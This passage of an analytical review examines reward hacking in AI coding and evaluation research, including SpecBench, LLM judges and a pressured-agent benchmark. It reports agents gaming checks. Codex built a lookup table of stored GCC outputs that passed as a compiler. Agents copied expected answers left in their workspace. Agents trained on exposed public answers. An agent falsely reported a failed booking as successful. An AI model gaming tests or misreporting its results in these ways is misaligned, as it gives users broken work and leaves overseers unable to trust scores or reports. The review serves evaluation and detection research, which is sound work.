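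The answers may be missing partly because responses grew to fill the limit of 256 tokens and were cut off before the answer line. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet separate this from a learned habit of not answering. They also offer a proof that never answering is optimal under the reward. The proof assumes that the answer line doesn't affect the rewarded features, so a response would get the same reward with or without it if there were no length limit.

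The collapse is weak evidence about legal skill, because the model started at chance and only about 35 answers remained after training. Of these, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% of the answers before training, but the sample is too small to show an improvement. In a smaller test of 84 questions, the trained model gave five answers and got one right. Accuracy on that test fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, with no sign of an early rise. The experiment used a single random seed.

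Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect responses that merely look expert, but it depended almost entirely on length. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, and could no longer distinguish between responses. A monitor built from features that the reward favours will track the reward regardless of the quality of the work.

### Generous grades for dangerous code

Wahi's evidence about code comes from optimising a judge's prompt rather than a coding agent. The judge read existing directories of source code and rated qualities such as readability and robustness from 1 to 5. The loop rewrote the prompt to bring these ratings closer to a set of reference scores.

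The judge was generous to code that looked tidy:

- A backend service allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the service. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style. The human expert gave it 1.
- A user-interface component opened event subscriptions and never closed them. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.
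- A utility library contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. Wahi reports no expert score for this one.

In the library case, the judge had noticed the error handling but valued it wrongly, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped. Judges also misjudged which faults in contracts were most serious. One failed an agent for missing a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal.

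If a developer trained a coding agent on the code judge's grades, better names and comments would raise the agent's reward, but releasing memory might not. This is an inference from the judge's mistakes, and Wahi's experiments did not test it.

Wahi then tried to improve the judge in six rounds, using 54 directories. Exact agreement is the share of directories on which the judge's score matched the reference score, and mean absolute error is the average difference between the two scores, ignoring sign.

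| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for backend memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

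Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. The sixth round kept the rubric unchanged and had the model write its rationale before the score instead of after it. Because a language model writes from left to right, this order lets it base the score on the rationale instead of having to justify a score it has already written.

The improvement is plausible but small, and each round was run only once. Agreement went from 25 directories in the first round to 23 in the fifth and 28 in the sixth. The five-directory gain between the last two rounds measures the effect of the order alone, while the whole campaign gained three directories.

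The reference scores are another weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. For the other 39, Wahi used a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, so the table mostly measures agreement between one model and another. Wahi acknowledges that this puts a model in the position of authority the paper argues against. Human reviewers did assign the contract and compliance labels.

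A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories agreed with human scores on 80% of them, but agreement was only 51.9% across all 54. If those 15 were the ones the engineers scored, agreement on the rest was about 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but some of it could come from the change from human to model labels.

### Rewriting a rubric from real outcomes

Wahi concludes that rewording a rubric does not fix a judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* reports a slightly more hopeful result for rubrics revised against known outcomes. Its agents handled customer service and online shopping, and a generic judge tended to pass failed attempts that ended with a confident report. In one such attempt, the booking system replied that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and the judge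 passed it.

The remedy, called RubricForge, starts with the generic rubric, which the judge uses to grade attempts whose outcomes are already known from the simulator. A model is then given the attempts that the judge graded wrongly, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure, such as whether the agent actually fulfilled the request with the user's confirmation. The search keeps the version that agrees best with outcomes on a separate validation set and freezes it.

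On 62 new customer-service attempts, 52 of which had failed, the judge using the generic rubric passed nine of the failures and the judge using the revised rubric passed six. The paper describes this one-third reduction as roughly half. The judges disagreed only on those three attempts, all from the airline tasks, which is too few for a difference in overall agreement to reach statistical significance. On the shopping tasks, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

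Even the revised judge would be a weak basis for selection. Of the eight customer-service attempts it passed, two (25%) had really succeeded, compared with 18% for the generic judge and 16% for attempts picked at random. Both judges rejected eight of the ten real successes. A single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might do better. The experiment shows that using real outcomes to revise a judge's rubric can remove some of its errors. It did not optimise an agent against the new rubric, so it does not show how long the rubric would stay reliable once an optimiser searched for the remaining errors.

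### Faults in the parser and the labels

An optimiser can also exploit faults outside the judge. In an early version of Wahi's calibration loop, the optimiser replaced the code judge's rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge wrote loose prose without the required fields. The program that read its ratings found no scores and silently entered 3 for every quality. Mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the prompt with the placeholder. On a five-point scale, a constant 3 is never more than two points off, whereas the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s could be off by three or four.

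A person discovered this in an audit. Wahi's count of 13 rejections and reversions by the automatic checks still includes the incident, so it somewhat overstates what those checks caught. RubricForge's parser uses the safer default of treating any unreadable verdict as a fail. But strictness can also cause problems. After another of Wahi's patches, an agent returned correct findings as a list where the scoring program expected a different structure, and the program crashed. Depending on the set-up, such a crash either stopped the run or gave correct work a score of zero.

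A corrupted label did more damage because it made an agent worse at its task. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but received a compliant label. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, and the score improved because the agent stopped finding a real defect. A more capable judge would not have helped if it still had to follow the label.

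### Impossible cases

Another labelling mistake turned out to be useful. One case in a suite of 47 contract tests required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract supports that answer, yet some early runs scored 47 out of 47.

The logs show that the agents, which could read files, found the expected answer in results left in their workspace from earlier evaluations and copied it. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning, "We will output this exact string." With the old files cleared and the tools removed, the same prompt scored 68.1%. Scores on five other suites also fell from 100%, to between 35.3% and 88.9%.

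Copied answers may not explain all of the difference, because removing tools can also hinder honest work. In one tool-free set-up, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file. Adding a correction below that instruction fixed only two of them. The other two passed once the same correction was placed above the instruction and explicitly given priority.

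Wahi now deliberately plants impossible cases. With one in a suite of 47, an honest agent can score at most 46, so a perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. In a follow-up paper, Wahi treats such a pass as a warning rather than proof of cheating, since coincidence, a badly written case or an unrelated bug could also cause it. Wahi recommends reporting these cases separately from ordinary accuracy, because an agent should not gain credit for a deliberately wrong answer.

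The method tests for leaked answers. It would not have caught the vocabulary preamble, because standard legal terms don't lead an agent to object to a full stop. An agent that copied answers selectively could also fail the planted case and go undetected, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

### A gain on held-out cases

Wahi argues that one run produced genuine improvement. It used the largest suite, 100 cases in which the agent proposes edits to commercial contracts. The optimiser worked on 81 of them and never saw the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and by 10.5 on the held-out ones, and Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. The first patch passed every check, and no regression followed.

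The gains are nine cases in the training set and two in the held-out set. A gain of two is small, since re-running an unchanged suite can move the result by one. The rise in both scores is evidence against the simplest kind of overfitting, in which the prompt memorises its training cases. But a model judge marked both groups against written assertions, so a phrasing it happened to favour could have raised both scores. To check whether the edits improved in more than their phrasing, contract reviewers could compare the agent's edits from before and after the patch, without knowing which were which.

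## Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

Program tests run the code, so favoured phrasing can't raise scores as it did with Wahi's model judges. Their weakness is that they may not check everything the code should do. An agent that can run the tests while it works gets feedback only on what they check.

SpecBench, a benchmark released in May 2026, measures how much this matters. It consists of 30 systems-programming tasks, such as writing a compiler, a database or a network protocol. The agent receives a written specification and has to build the whole program from scratch. The reference implementations range from 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

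Each task has two sets of tests. A visible test checks one feature of the specification on its own, and the agent can use these tests as it works. The hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would. In the C compiler task, visible tests cover things like pointers, structs and loops separately, while a hidden test might read the members of a struct inside a loop that also does pointer arithmetic. The benchmark's measure is

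gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate,

in percentage points. The SpecBench team calls it the reward hacking gap, reward hacking being the practice of raising a score in ways that don't serve its purpose. They argue that the specification and the visible tests contain everything an honest agent needs to pass the hidden tests too. That holds only if the agent is capable of building the program in the first place.

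The number of tests varies greatly between tasks. The compiler task has 46 visible and 299 hidden tests, but the SQL database task has only 15 and 11, so a single hidden test there is worth nine points. (The published task list has 31 entries rather than 30, a discrepancy that makes no difference to the examples below.)

### Three search strategies

The team tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source harness, running several other models. They put each agent in an outer loop that called it repeatedly, with a limit of ten minutes per call, or twenty for compilers. The three versions of this loop differed in what they did with earlier results.

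The Ralph loop is the simplest. Each round continues from the previous round's code, whether or not it improved. Autoresearch, published by Andrej Karpathy in March 2026, also develops a single sequence of versions but keeps the best one so far.

AIDE keeps every version of the code in a tree. According to *AIDE* (2025), an evaluator gives each version a single score, a search policy picks the version to work on next, and the model receives the code and a summary of earlier attempts. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes the policy for a set-up with 30 versions per run. The agent first writes five separate drafts. The program then chooses at random between repairing a broken version and improving the working version with the highest score.

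In SpecBench that score comes from the visible tests, so the hidden tests don't affect which version is kept. The team found that the choice of loop affected the gap less than the model's capability did.

The SpecBench authors have a commercial interest in the comparison. Their company sells a code optimiser that searches with "our AIDE algorithm", so a finding that the search method matters little is convenient for the company, Weco. However, their most damaging example comes from an AIDE run.

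### Gaps on large tasks and in long searches

Every agent's visible score was close to the maximum, so these scores hardly distinguished one agent from another. Models that ranked lower on SWE-bench passed about as many visible tests as higher-ranked ones but substantially fewer hidden tests.

The gap was also larger for larger programs. The team fitted a line to the 90th-percentile gap, the value that only the worst tenth of results exceed, and found that it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The abstract gives 28 points and leaves out that the figure describes the worst results, not typical ones. The line would rise by about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. But its R² is 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

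Larger tasks also differ from smaller ones in programming language and in how densely the visible tests cover them. Seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python. None of the nine largest do, and eight of them use C, where a small memory error can crash the whole program. The JSON parser has 45 visible tests, or 30 per thousand lines of the reference program, while the kernel has 36, or about one per three thousand lines. Larger programs may therefore have larger gaps partly because their visible tests cover less of them. Writing more tests for a large program might make its gap smaller than the fitted line suggests, although the experiment on richer tests described below gives only mixed support for this.

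More search did not reliably close the gap, and it often made the largest gaps larger. There are two plausible reasons. Once several versions pass every visible test, their scores are tied, so further search can't use the score to find the one that combines features properly. Longer search is also more likely to produce an exploit, as in the example based on Gans's numbers, and one exploit is enough if the highest-scoring version is always kept.

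### A compiler made of stored answers

This happened in a run where Codex, under AIDE, had to write a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions the machine can run. Codex had access to GCC, an established C compiler, on the same machine. It ran the visible test programs through GCC and recorded what each one printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that matched a fingerprint of each test program's text with the recorded output. Given a program, the resulting "compiler" computed the fingerprint, looked up the output and produced code that printed it, so it failed on any program that wasn't in the table.

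An earlier version in the same search tree was a real compiler of 7,900 lines.

| Version | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE already had a partly working compiler, but it selected the table, which could not compile any new programs, because the table's visible score was higher. In Gans's example, the bad output scored only slightly higher on the proxy. Here the table led by 44 points, so a modest amount of noise in the scores would not have led AIDE to keep the real compiler.

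AIDE stores every version, so the real compiler was still available. Testing both versions on one new C program would have been enough to identify it.

### A database whose features didn't combine

The most common failure was quite different. SQL, a language for querying databases, has features that depend heavily on one another. JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY collects rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and every piece passed the visible test for its own feature.

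One hidden test joins a table of employees to a table of departments, groups the result by a column that came from the join, and filters the groups. The grouping code needs a record of which columns the join produced. In the program the team examined, the program's parts shared no record of columns, table aliases or running totals, so the grouping code couldn't find the column and the query failed. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

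The team doesn't regard this as deliberate gaming. Each piece of code was a reasonable way to pass its test, and no test required the shared structure that would connect the pieces. A hurried human programmer working through the same tests might well write the same code. Still, the user would have a database that failed on ordinary queries, and the visible score would not reveal the problem.

### Claude's C compiler

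The team also ran the compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, which was not built for SpecBench. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in parallel. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. AIDE runs on the same task had a median gap of 55 points.

Nearly all the failures occurred because Claude's compiler accepted invalid programs. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 contain invalid C that a compiler should reject, such as a call with too many arguments or a variable declared twice. The compiler accepted many of these programs, although it passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs. If that rate covers all 238 valid programs, the compiler rejected at most 18 of the 61 invalid ones. The SpecBench team traces this to the compiler's development tests, a GCC collection known as the torture suite, which checks that valid programs run correctly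 but not that the compiler rejects invalid ones.

These 61 tests make the gap harder to interpret for every agent, because they don't combine features that the visible tests check separately. A compiler that handled all valid programs perfectly but rejected no invalid ones would score 100% on visible tests of valid features and just under 80% on the hidden set. It would show a gap of about 20 points even though it combined features correctly and made no attempt to game the score.

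The comparison also favours Claude's compiler. 150 of the hidden tests come from the same torture suite that guided its development, although the team presents SpecBench as an independent test of it. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed 99 of the remaining 149 (about 66%), and its gap on those would be about 31 points.

Accounts of how the compiler was built also differ. The SpecBench team describes 186,000 lines written under continuous human supervision, developed entirely against the torture suite and passing all of it. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents worked without active human intervention, in a loop much like Ralph, and produced 100,000 lines that passed 99% of most suites, including the torture suite. The compiler may have grown afterwards, since Carlini planned to let Claude keep working on it. Either way, it is poor evidence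 for the team's claim that a gap remains even with careful human guidance. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and surrounding tools, and he warned that an imperfect verifier would lead Claude to solve the wrong problem.

He also had the agents compile real software, including the Linux kernel and several databases. This is a much broader check than the torture suite, but it would leave the same gap, because working software rarely contains the errors a compiler is supposed to reject.

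Compiler specialists disagree about how closely the compiler is fitted to its tests. Lattner (2026), who created the widely used LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the source code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He concluded that several design choices favoured passing tests over general solutions, and expected the compiler to generalise poorly beyond its test suite. Regehr (2026) tested it on new, random C programs from Csmith and YARPGen, two tools his research group makes to expose compiler bugs. At first, the compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr gave small failing examples to Codex, which fixed 11 bugs. After that, about 200,000 further programs from each tool produced no wrong results.

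For the part of C that these tools generate, Regehr's result is strong evidence that the compiler was not specialised to its tests. A table of stored answers would have failed on nearly every random program, and 11 repairs would not have changed that. His check doesn't cover invalid programs, so it doesn't address the fault that SpecBench found. It does suggest that many of the remaining errors were ordinary bugs that an agent could fix once someone supplied a failing example.

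### Adding tests of combined features

The SpecBench team next tested whether agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test asks for them. If so, adding visible tests of combinations should help. The team kept the hidden tests the same and compared the original visible tests with two richer sets. One added tests of several features together, and the other went further by adding combinations about as difficult as those in the hidden tests.

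Letting the agent see tests of combinations narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 in the SQL task, but widened it by 25 points in the C compiler task and barely changed it in several others. The team concludes that richer tests help when an agent has the skill but lacks feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right. In a compiler, many parts depend on each other, so a change made to pass one new test can make another test fail.

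Both headline figures should be interpreted with caution. With 11 hidden tests, a fall in the gap from 35 points to 9 amounts to about three tests if the visible score stayed the same. The starting gap was also 35 points, compared with 65 for the program described above, which shows how much the gap can vary within a single task.

The gap can also shrink without any improvement in the program, because adding difficult tests to the visible set may lower the visible score. Suppose an agent passes all the original visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, then passes 80% of an enlarged visible set. Its gap falls from 40 points to 20 with the same code. Only the hidden pass rate would show whether the agent's programs had improved.

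On some tasks the gap hardly moved, which the team takes as a sign that the combinations were too hard for the agents. This explanation works better if the visible score covered only the original tests. If it also included the new tests, agents that couldn't combine features should have failed the visible combinations too, and their visible score should have dropped towards their hidden one. If the gap still didn't move, the agents were passing the combinations they could see and failing similar ones they couldn't, which points to overfitting.

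The gap between the compiler's visible and hidden scores could have widened for at least two reasons. If the visible score didn't rise, the hidden score must have fallen by at least 25 points, which would be expected if the agent broke old features while adding new ones. Stored answers could also widen the gap, because a lookup table handles fifty more visible tests as easily as the first fifty. Smaller changes and regression tests might help with broken features, while addressing stored answers requires removing GCC from the agent's machine or trying the compiler on new programs.

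### Gaming or inability

The team sorted the finished programs into genuine solutions, programs with isolated features, programs that missed edge cases, and deliberate exploits. Most of the failures behind the gaps were isolated features and missed edge cases. Deliberate exploits were rare, so "reward hacking gap" is a loaded name. Weaker models produced more isolated features and fewer genuine solutions than stronger ones.

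A weak agent would produce roughly this result, because writing code to pass one small test is easier than designing a database in which all the parts share information. Deliberate gaming, however, takes some skill. Codex had to notice that GCC was available, work out that the visible outputs were fixed, and build a table that passed for a compiler.

Studies that isolate cheating find the opposite trend with capability. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass, much like Wahi's planted contract case, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own coding model, audited SWE-bench scores and found reward hacking far more common among newer and more capable models, though OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same rise. These findings are compatible with SpecBench's, because a stronger model may complete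 more of the work honestly and also be better at finding a shortcut when honest work fails. In SpecBench the first effect seems larger, because most of the gap comes from unfinished work.

Agents in the SQL task did much better once they could see tests of combinations, so at least part of that gap came from what the tests covered rather than from inability. A developer who ships the version with the highest visible score gets a faulty database whether the agent was cutting corners or doing its best, but the remedy depends on the cause. A stronger model may repair isolated features, but it may also be more likely to discover the lookup table.

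Reading the code can separate the two causes, which can't be done from a pair of percentages. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. It then compared ways of detecting this cheating and checked them against human review. A model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little. The code judge in Wahi's experiments was generous, but it had to rate the robustness of a backend service, which is much harder than recognising a table of stored outputs. Judging feature isolation in a large database is probably between the two in difficulty.

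A small gap doesn't show that a program is good either. Some AIDE runs on the compiler task had a gap of zero because the compiler didn't work at all, so ranking the compilers by gap would have put the broken ones first. Hidden tests can also miss the same faults as visible ones. In *Building to the Test* (2026), users asked agents for a software library. Agents that could run the tests sometimes passed them by putting the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration, while the library itself was unused or missing. Hidden tests that exercised only the demonstration would have passed too. Taking the tests away didn't solve the problem, because agents that couldn't run them built too little of the library.

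### The size of a gap and its growth

Even a large gap that comes from real gaming doesn't establish that repeated optimisation made the program worse. For that, one needs to know how both scores changed from round to round. If V is the visible score and H the hidden one, then over any number of rounds

change in gap = change in V − change in H.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores can grow even as the code improves. Suppose an early version of a database passes 40% of visible tests and 20% of hidden ones, and a later version passes 100% and 60%. The gap has doubled from 20 points to 40, so the visible score overstates quality by more than before, but the hidden score has tripled and the user has a much better database. If the later version had instead passed 100% and 10%, the gap would also have grown, but quality would have declined, as far as the hidden tests can measure it,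 and the user would have been better off with the early version.

Much of SpecBench's evidence is about the size of gaps at the end of a run. It also finds that more search often widens the upper tail, but a wider gap could occur with either version of the database. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to score intermediate versions of the code on both sets of tests, as the same team did in an earlier study of GPU programs.

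The C compiler run has two such points. Its hidden score fell from 43% to 0% when the search moved from the real compiler to the table, so selection did make the result worse. For the SQL database with the 65-point gap, only the final scores are known. The search may have replaced a better earlier design, or it may have improved the database in every round and still failed many hidden tests.

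## More rounds against the same score

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study of GPU programs by the SpecBench team, scored the agents' code at intermediate steps as well as at the end. The team presented it at the ICLR 2026 Workshop on AI with Recursive Self-Improvement and reprinted it in full as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026).

The agents worked on two kinds of problem. The first was to speed up kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU), such as normalising the numbers that pass through a neural network. For each of 43 operations, the agent received a working kernel and tried to write a faster one. Its public score was the new kernel's speed when run alone, relative to the original. The researchers kept a private score, the speed at which a whole neural network trained using the new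 kernel. The second kind consisted of ten programming-contest tasks, such as scheduling and packing. The public score for these used a limited set of test cases, and the private score used the full set.

Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step the agent edited the code and ran the public evaluation, and a tree search chose which version to develop next. The design has three models, five settings and three runs of each combination, for a total of 1,935 kernel runs and 450 contest runs.

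Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if it improved on the starting code's public score but not on its private score. This happened in 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of contest runs. Neither figure measures how often an agent set out to cheat. Some kernels worked only for a narrow range of inputs or could not support training, but a legitimate kernel can also count as a hack. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, a kernel that is twice as fast speeds up training by only 0.5%, which a slight timing variation can hide. On the contest tasks, hacking means overfitting to the public test cases.

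The models ranked differently on the two sets of tasks. With no remedy in place, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels (84.0%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (81.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex (70.5%). On the contest tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest rate (55.7%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (43.3%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (33.3%). Ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from this reversal, but the results don't suggest that one model was generally more prone to hacking than the others.

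### From 10 steps to 100

The abstract also reports that kernel hacking rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. Since every run had 100 steps, the 100-step figure should match the overall rate of 73.8%. The mix of settings doesn't explain the difference, because the rate without any remedy was higher, at 78.5%.

The likeliest explanation is that the figures measure different things. In the body of the paper, Zhao and colleagues describe 26.4% and 57.8% as the difference between two success rates. Runs that gained on both scores cancel out, which leaves

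share with a public gain − share with a private gain = H − Q,

where H is the share of runs with only a public gain (the hacking rate) and Q is the share with only a private gain. If H is 73.8% and the difference is 57.8%, then Q must be 16%. That is a lot of kernels that helped training without being faster alone, given that the search selected for speed alone.

The figures would also agree if the 73.8% covered only runs with a public gain and Q were close to zero. In that case, 78% of all runs would have had a public gain. However, the paper defines the hacking rate over all tasks, and its chart caption describes the plotted quantity as the hacking share itself. The published numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

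Here too, the difference can grow while both scores improve, so the rise does not show that the kernels got worse. The search keeps its best public score, so the share of runs with a public gain cannot fall. Early on, many runs had probably not yet beaten the original kernel in isolation, so they could not count as hacks. If, for example, public gains went from 35% of runs to 80% and private gains from 9% to 22%, the difference would grow from 26 points to 58. Zhao and colleagues think that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later ones increasingly find exploits. Private success rates at each step would test that explanation, but the paper gives only the difference.

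### Asking the agent to review its own work

Four of the five settings included a remedy called retrospection. The program showed the model its edits and scores so far and prompted it to assess whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, the program added the model's criticism to later prompts. The scoring method stayed the same. The table gives the hacking rates.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Contest tasks |
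|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two review settings lowered the rate on the kernel tasks, by 17 and 19 points. One was reviewing 15% of steps, but reviewing 10% or 20% had no effect. There is no obvious reason for that difference, so the result needs repeating. The other was reviewing each new best score, which is a more plausible remedy because that is when an exploit would first raise the score. But this setting also had the highest rate on the contest tasks, about 21 points above the rate with no review.

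A lower hacking rate doesn't necessarily mean better kernels. An agent that abandons a suspicious speedup and returns to the original code no longer counts as hacking, but the user's kernel is no faster than before.

### Gains that come from unstable timing

A gain in the public score can also disappear in the private test because it was only measurement noise. Running times vary with whatever else the machine is doing, so a search that keeps the fastest measurement will favour lucky ones, as the regressional form of Goodhart's law predicts.

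In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on three benchmarks in which agents speed up real repositories. They ran each task's reference patch, a known optimisation from the repository's history, three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

| Benchmark | Reference patches | Faster in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical variation between runs |
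|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |

No agent had optimised these patches against the benchmark, so exploitation can't explain the failures. SWE-Perf had the least variation between runs, but its patches hardly changed the running time, so even small shifts could turn a gain into a loss. SWE-Perf had originally accepted a patch only if its estimated gain exceeded 5%. Selecting patches by measured speed favours lucky timings, but variation of 1.4 points seems too small to make a patch with almost no effect appear to gain 5%. The original gains probably also depended on the machine or software used at the time.

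More rounds give the loop more chances to accept such errors. Suppose a change makes a program 1% slower, and the timing error has a standard deviation of one percentage point. A loop that accepts anything that measures faster will accept this change 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates the change by 1.53 points on average, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), so the change appears to be a gain of about half a per cent. If the loop tests ten such changes and times each one separately, it has an 82% chance of accepting at least one.

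Timing can also become less reliable as a program gets faster. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) describes nine tests in which an unchanged program always measured within 2% of its original speed. But repeated timings of one optimised version on the same input typically varied by 34% of their average, compared with 3.5% for the original. A plausible reason is that a fixed delay makes up more of a short run. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that if tests are too short, a disturbance of tens of milliseconds can be about as large as the difference between two solutions. A developer who measures noise only on the slow original may therefore underestimate it in later rounds, when the remaining gains are often small too.

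The rule for combining tasks can also make selection less reliable. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which a few low values can pull down sharply. An agent that matches the reference patch on 497 tasks but reaches only a thousandth of its speedup on the last one, the lowest value the rule allows, scores 0.33. Doubling its speed on the other 497 tasks raises the score only to 0.40, while matching the reference on the last task raises it to 1. The benchmark treats a failed patch as no edit, so a failure lowers the score this much only where the reference speedup is enormous. In the eight public submissions that Chen, Sun and colleagues analysed, the worst ten of 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. A loop that selected on this score would mostly favour versions that avoided a few extremely low results, and one unstable test on such a task could determine which version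 was kept.

Timing the same program again on the same workload separates noise from exploitation, because a lucky measurement usually won't repeat but an exploit's speedup will. The program really is fast on that workload, so exposing the exploit takes a different workload or a hidden correctness test. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) combines verified speedups and hidden tests with an audit of what the agent did, and reports that some of the largest raw speedups came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark.

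The kernel study used a cut-off of exactly 1.0 on both scores, so noise could push a borderline kernel to either side. But noise is unlikely to explain most of the result, because without a remedy, the average difference between public and private gains was 70% to 96% of the original performance, depending on the model.

### A user who keeps asking for more

In the kernel study, the pressure came from a search program. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studies pressure from a person. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 data-science tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions, such as predicting house prices or outlining polyps in medical images. The agent writes code that trains a model on one set of examples and makes predictions for a public set, whose correct answers are in the agent's workspace. The researchers also score the code on a private set that the agent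 never sees.

After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for a better one. The agent can then take up to ten actions, such as reading or editing a file, before a program trains and scores the model again. A run ends after 30 rounds or when the public score is perfect. Each of the 13 agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs.

A run counted as exploitative if the agent's code used the public answers as a shortcut in at least one round. GPT-5 mini flagged suspicious rounds and GPT-5.4 reviewed them. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 197 of 214 rounds, missed 15 exploits and raised two false alarms. The true count is probably somewhat higher than the reported one.

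Exploitation occurred in 403 runs (30%) and affected all 34 tasks and 12 of the 13 agents. The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but its breakdown by model family supports 403. The rates of 61.0% for the four GPT agents and 27.3% for the five Claude agents come to about 249 and 139 runs. That leaves about 15 for the LLaMA and DeepSeek agents, which fits the paper's statement that they rarely exploited.

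Among runs with an exploit, the median first exploit came in round 7 for GPT agents and round 10 for Claude agents. GPT agents mostly submitted the exposed answers, which ended the run at once with a perfect score. Claude agents more often used the less direct method of adding the answers to their training data, and a third of their exploitative runs continued to the round limit, compared with 7% for GPT agents.

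A run counts as exploitative after a single exploit, so the share of exploitative runs can only grow with the number of rounds, even if the agent's behaviour never changes. Suppose every GPT run had the same chance of a first exploit in each round, set so that 61% exploited within 30 rounds. The median first exploit would then come in round 12, or round 14 by the same calculation for Claude. The actual medians were earlier, so the data don't suggest that agents became more willing to exploit with repeated requests. The data don't rule out a gradual increase either, because agents that exploited almost immediately could mask one in other agents.

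In a smaller pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had five runs at predicting people's income from census data, with up to ten rounds per run. All ten runs became exploitative, on average in round 1.4 for GPT-5.4 and round 3.6 for Claude. The user's messages gave a target of 95% accuracy, but accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%, so the agents probably had no honest way to reach the target.

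### Capability, tone and instructions

More capable agents tended to have higher exploitation rates. Chen, Lau and colleagues found that the rank correlation between agents' private scores and their exploitation rates peaked at 0.77 after five rounds and was 0.72 after all 30. The age of the models may explain part of this, since the LLaMA and DeepSeek agents use older models than the rest.

Exploitation also distorts the capability measure. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs but ranked only slightly above the middle on private scores, because many of its runs ended early with a perfect public score, leaving little time for real modelling. The positive correlation between capability and exploitation agrees with *ImpossibleBench* but is opposite to the trend in *SpecBench*, where most of the gap came from unfinished work rather than shortcuts.

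The researchers then varied the user's tone, with four agents working on three tasks. That makes only 12 runs per row.

| User's tone | Exploited by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance (relative rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
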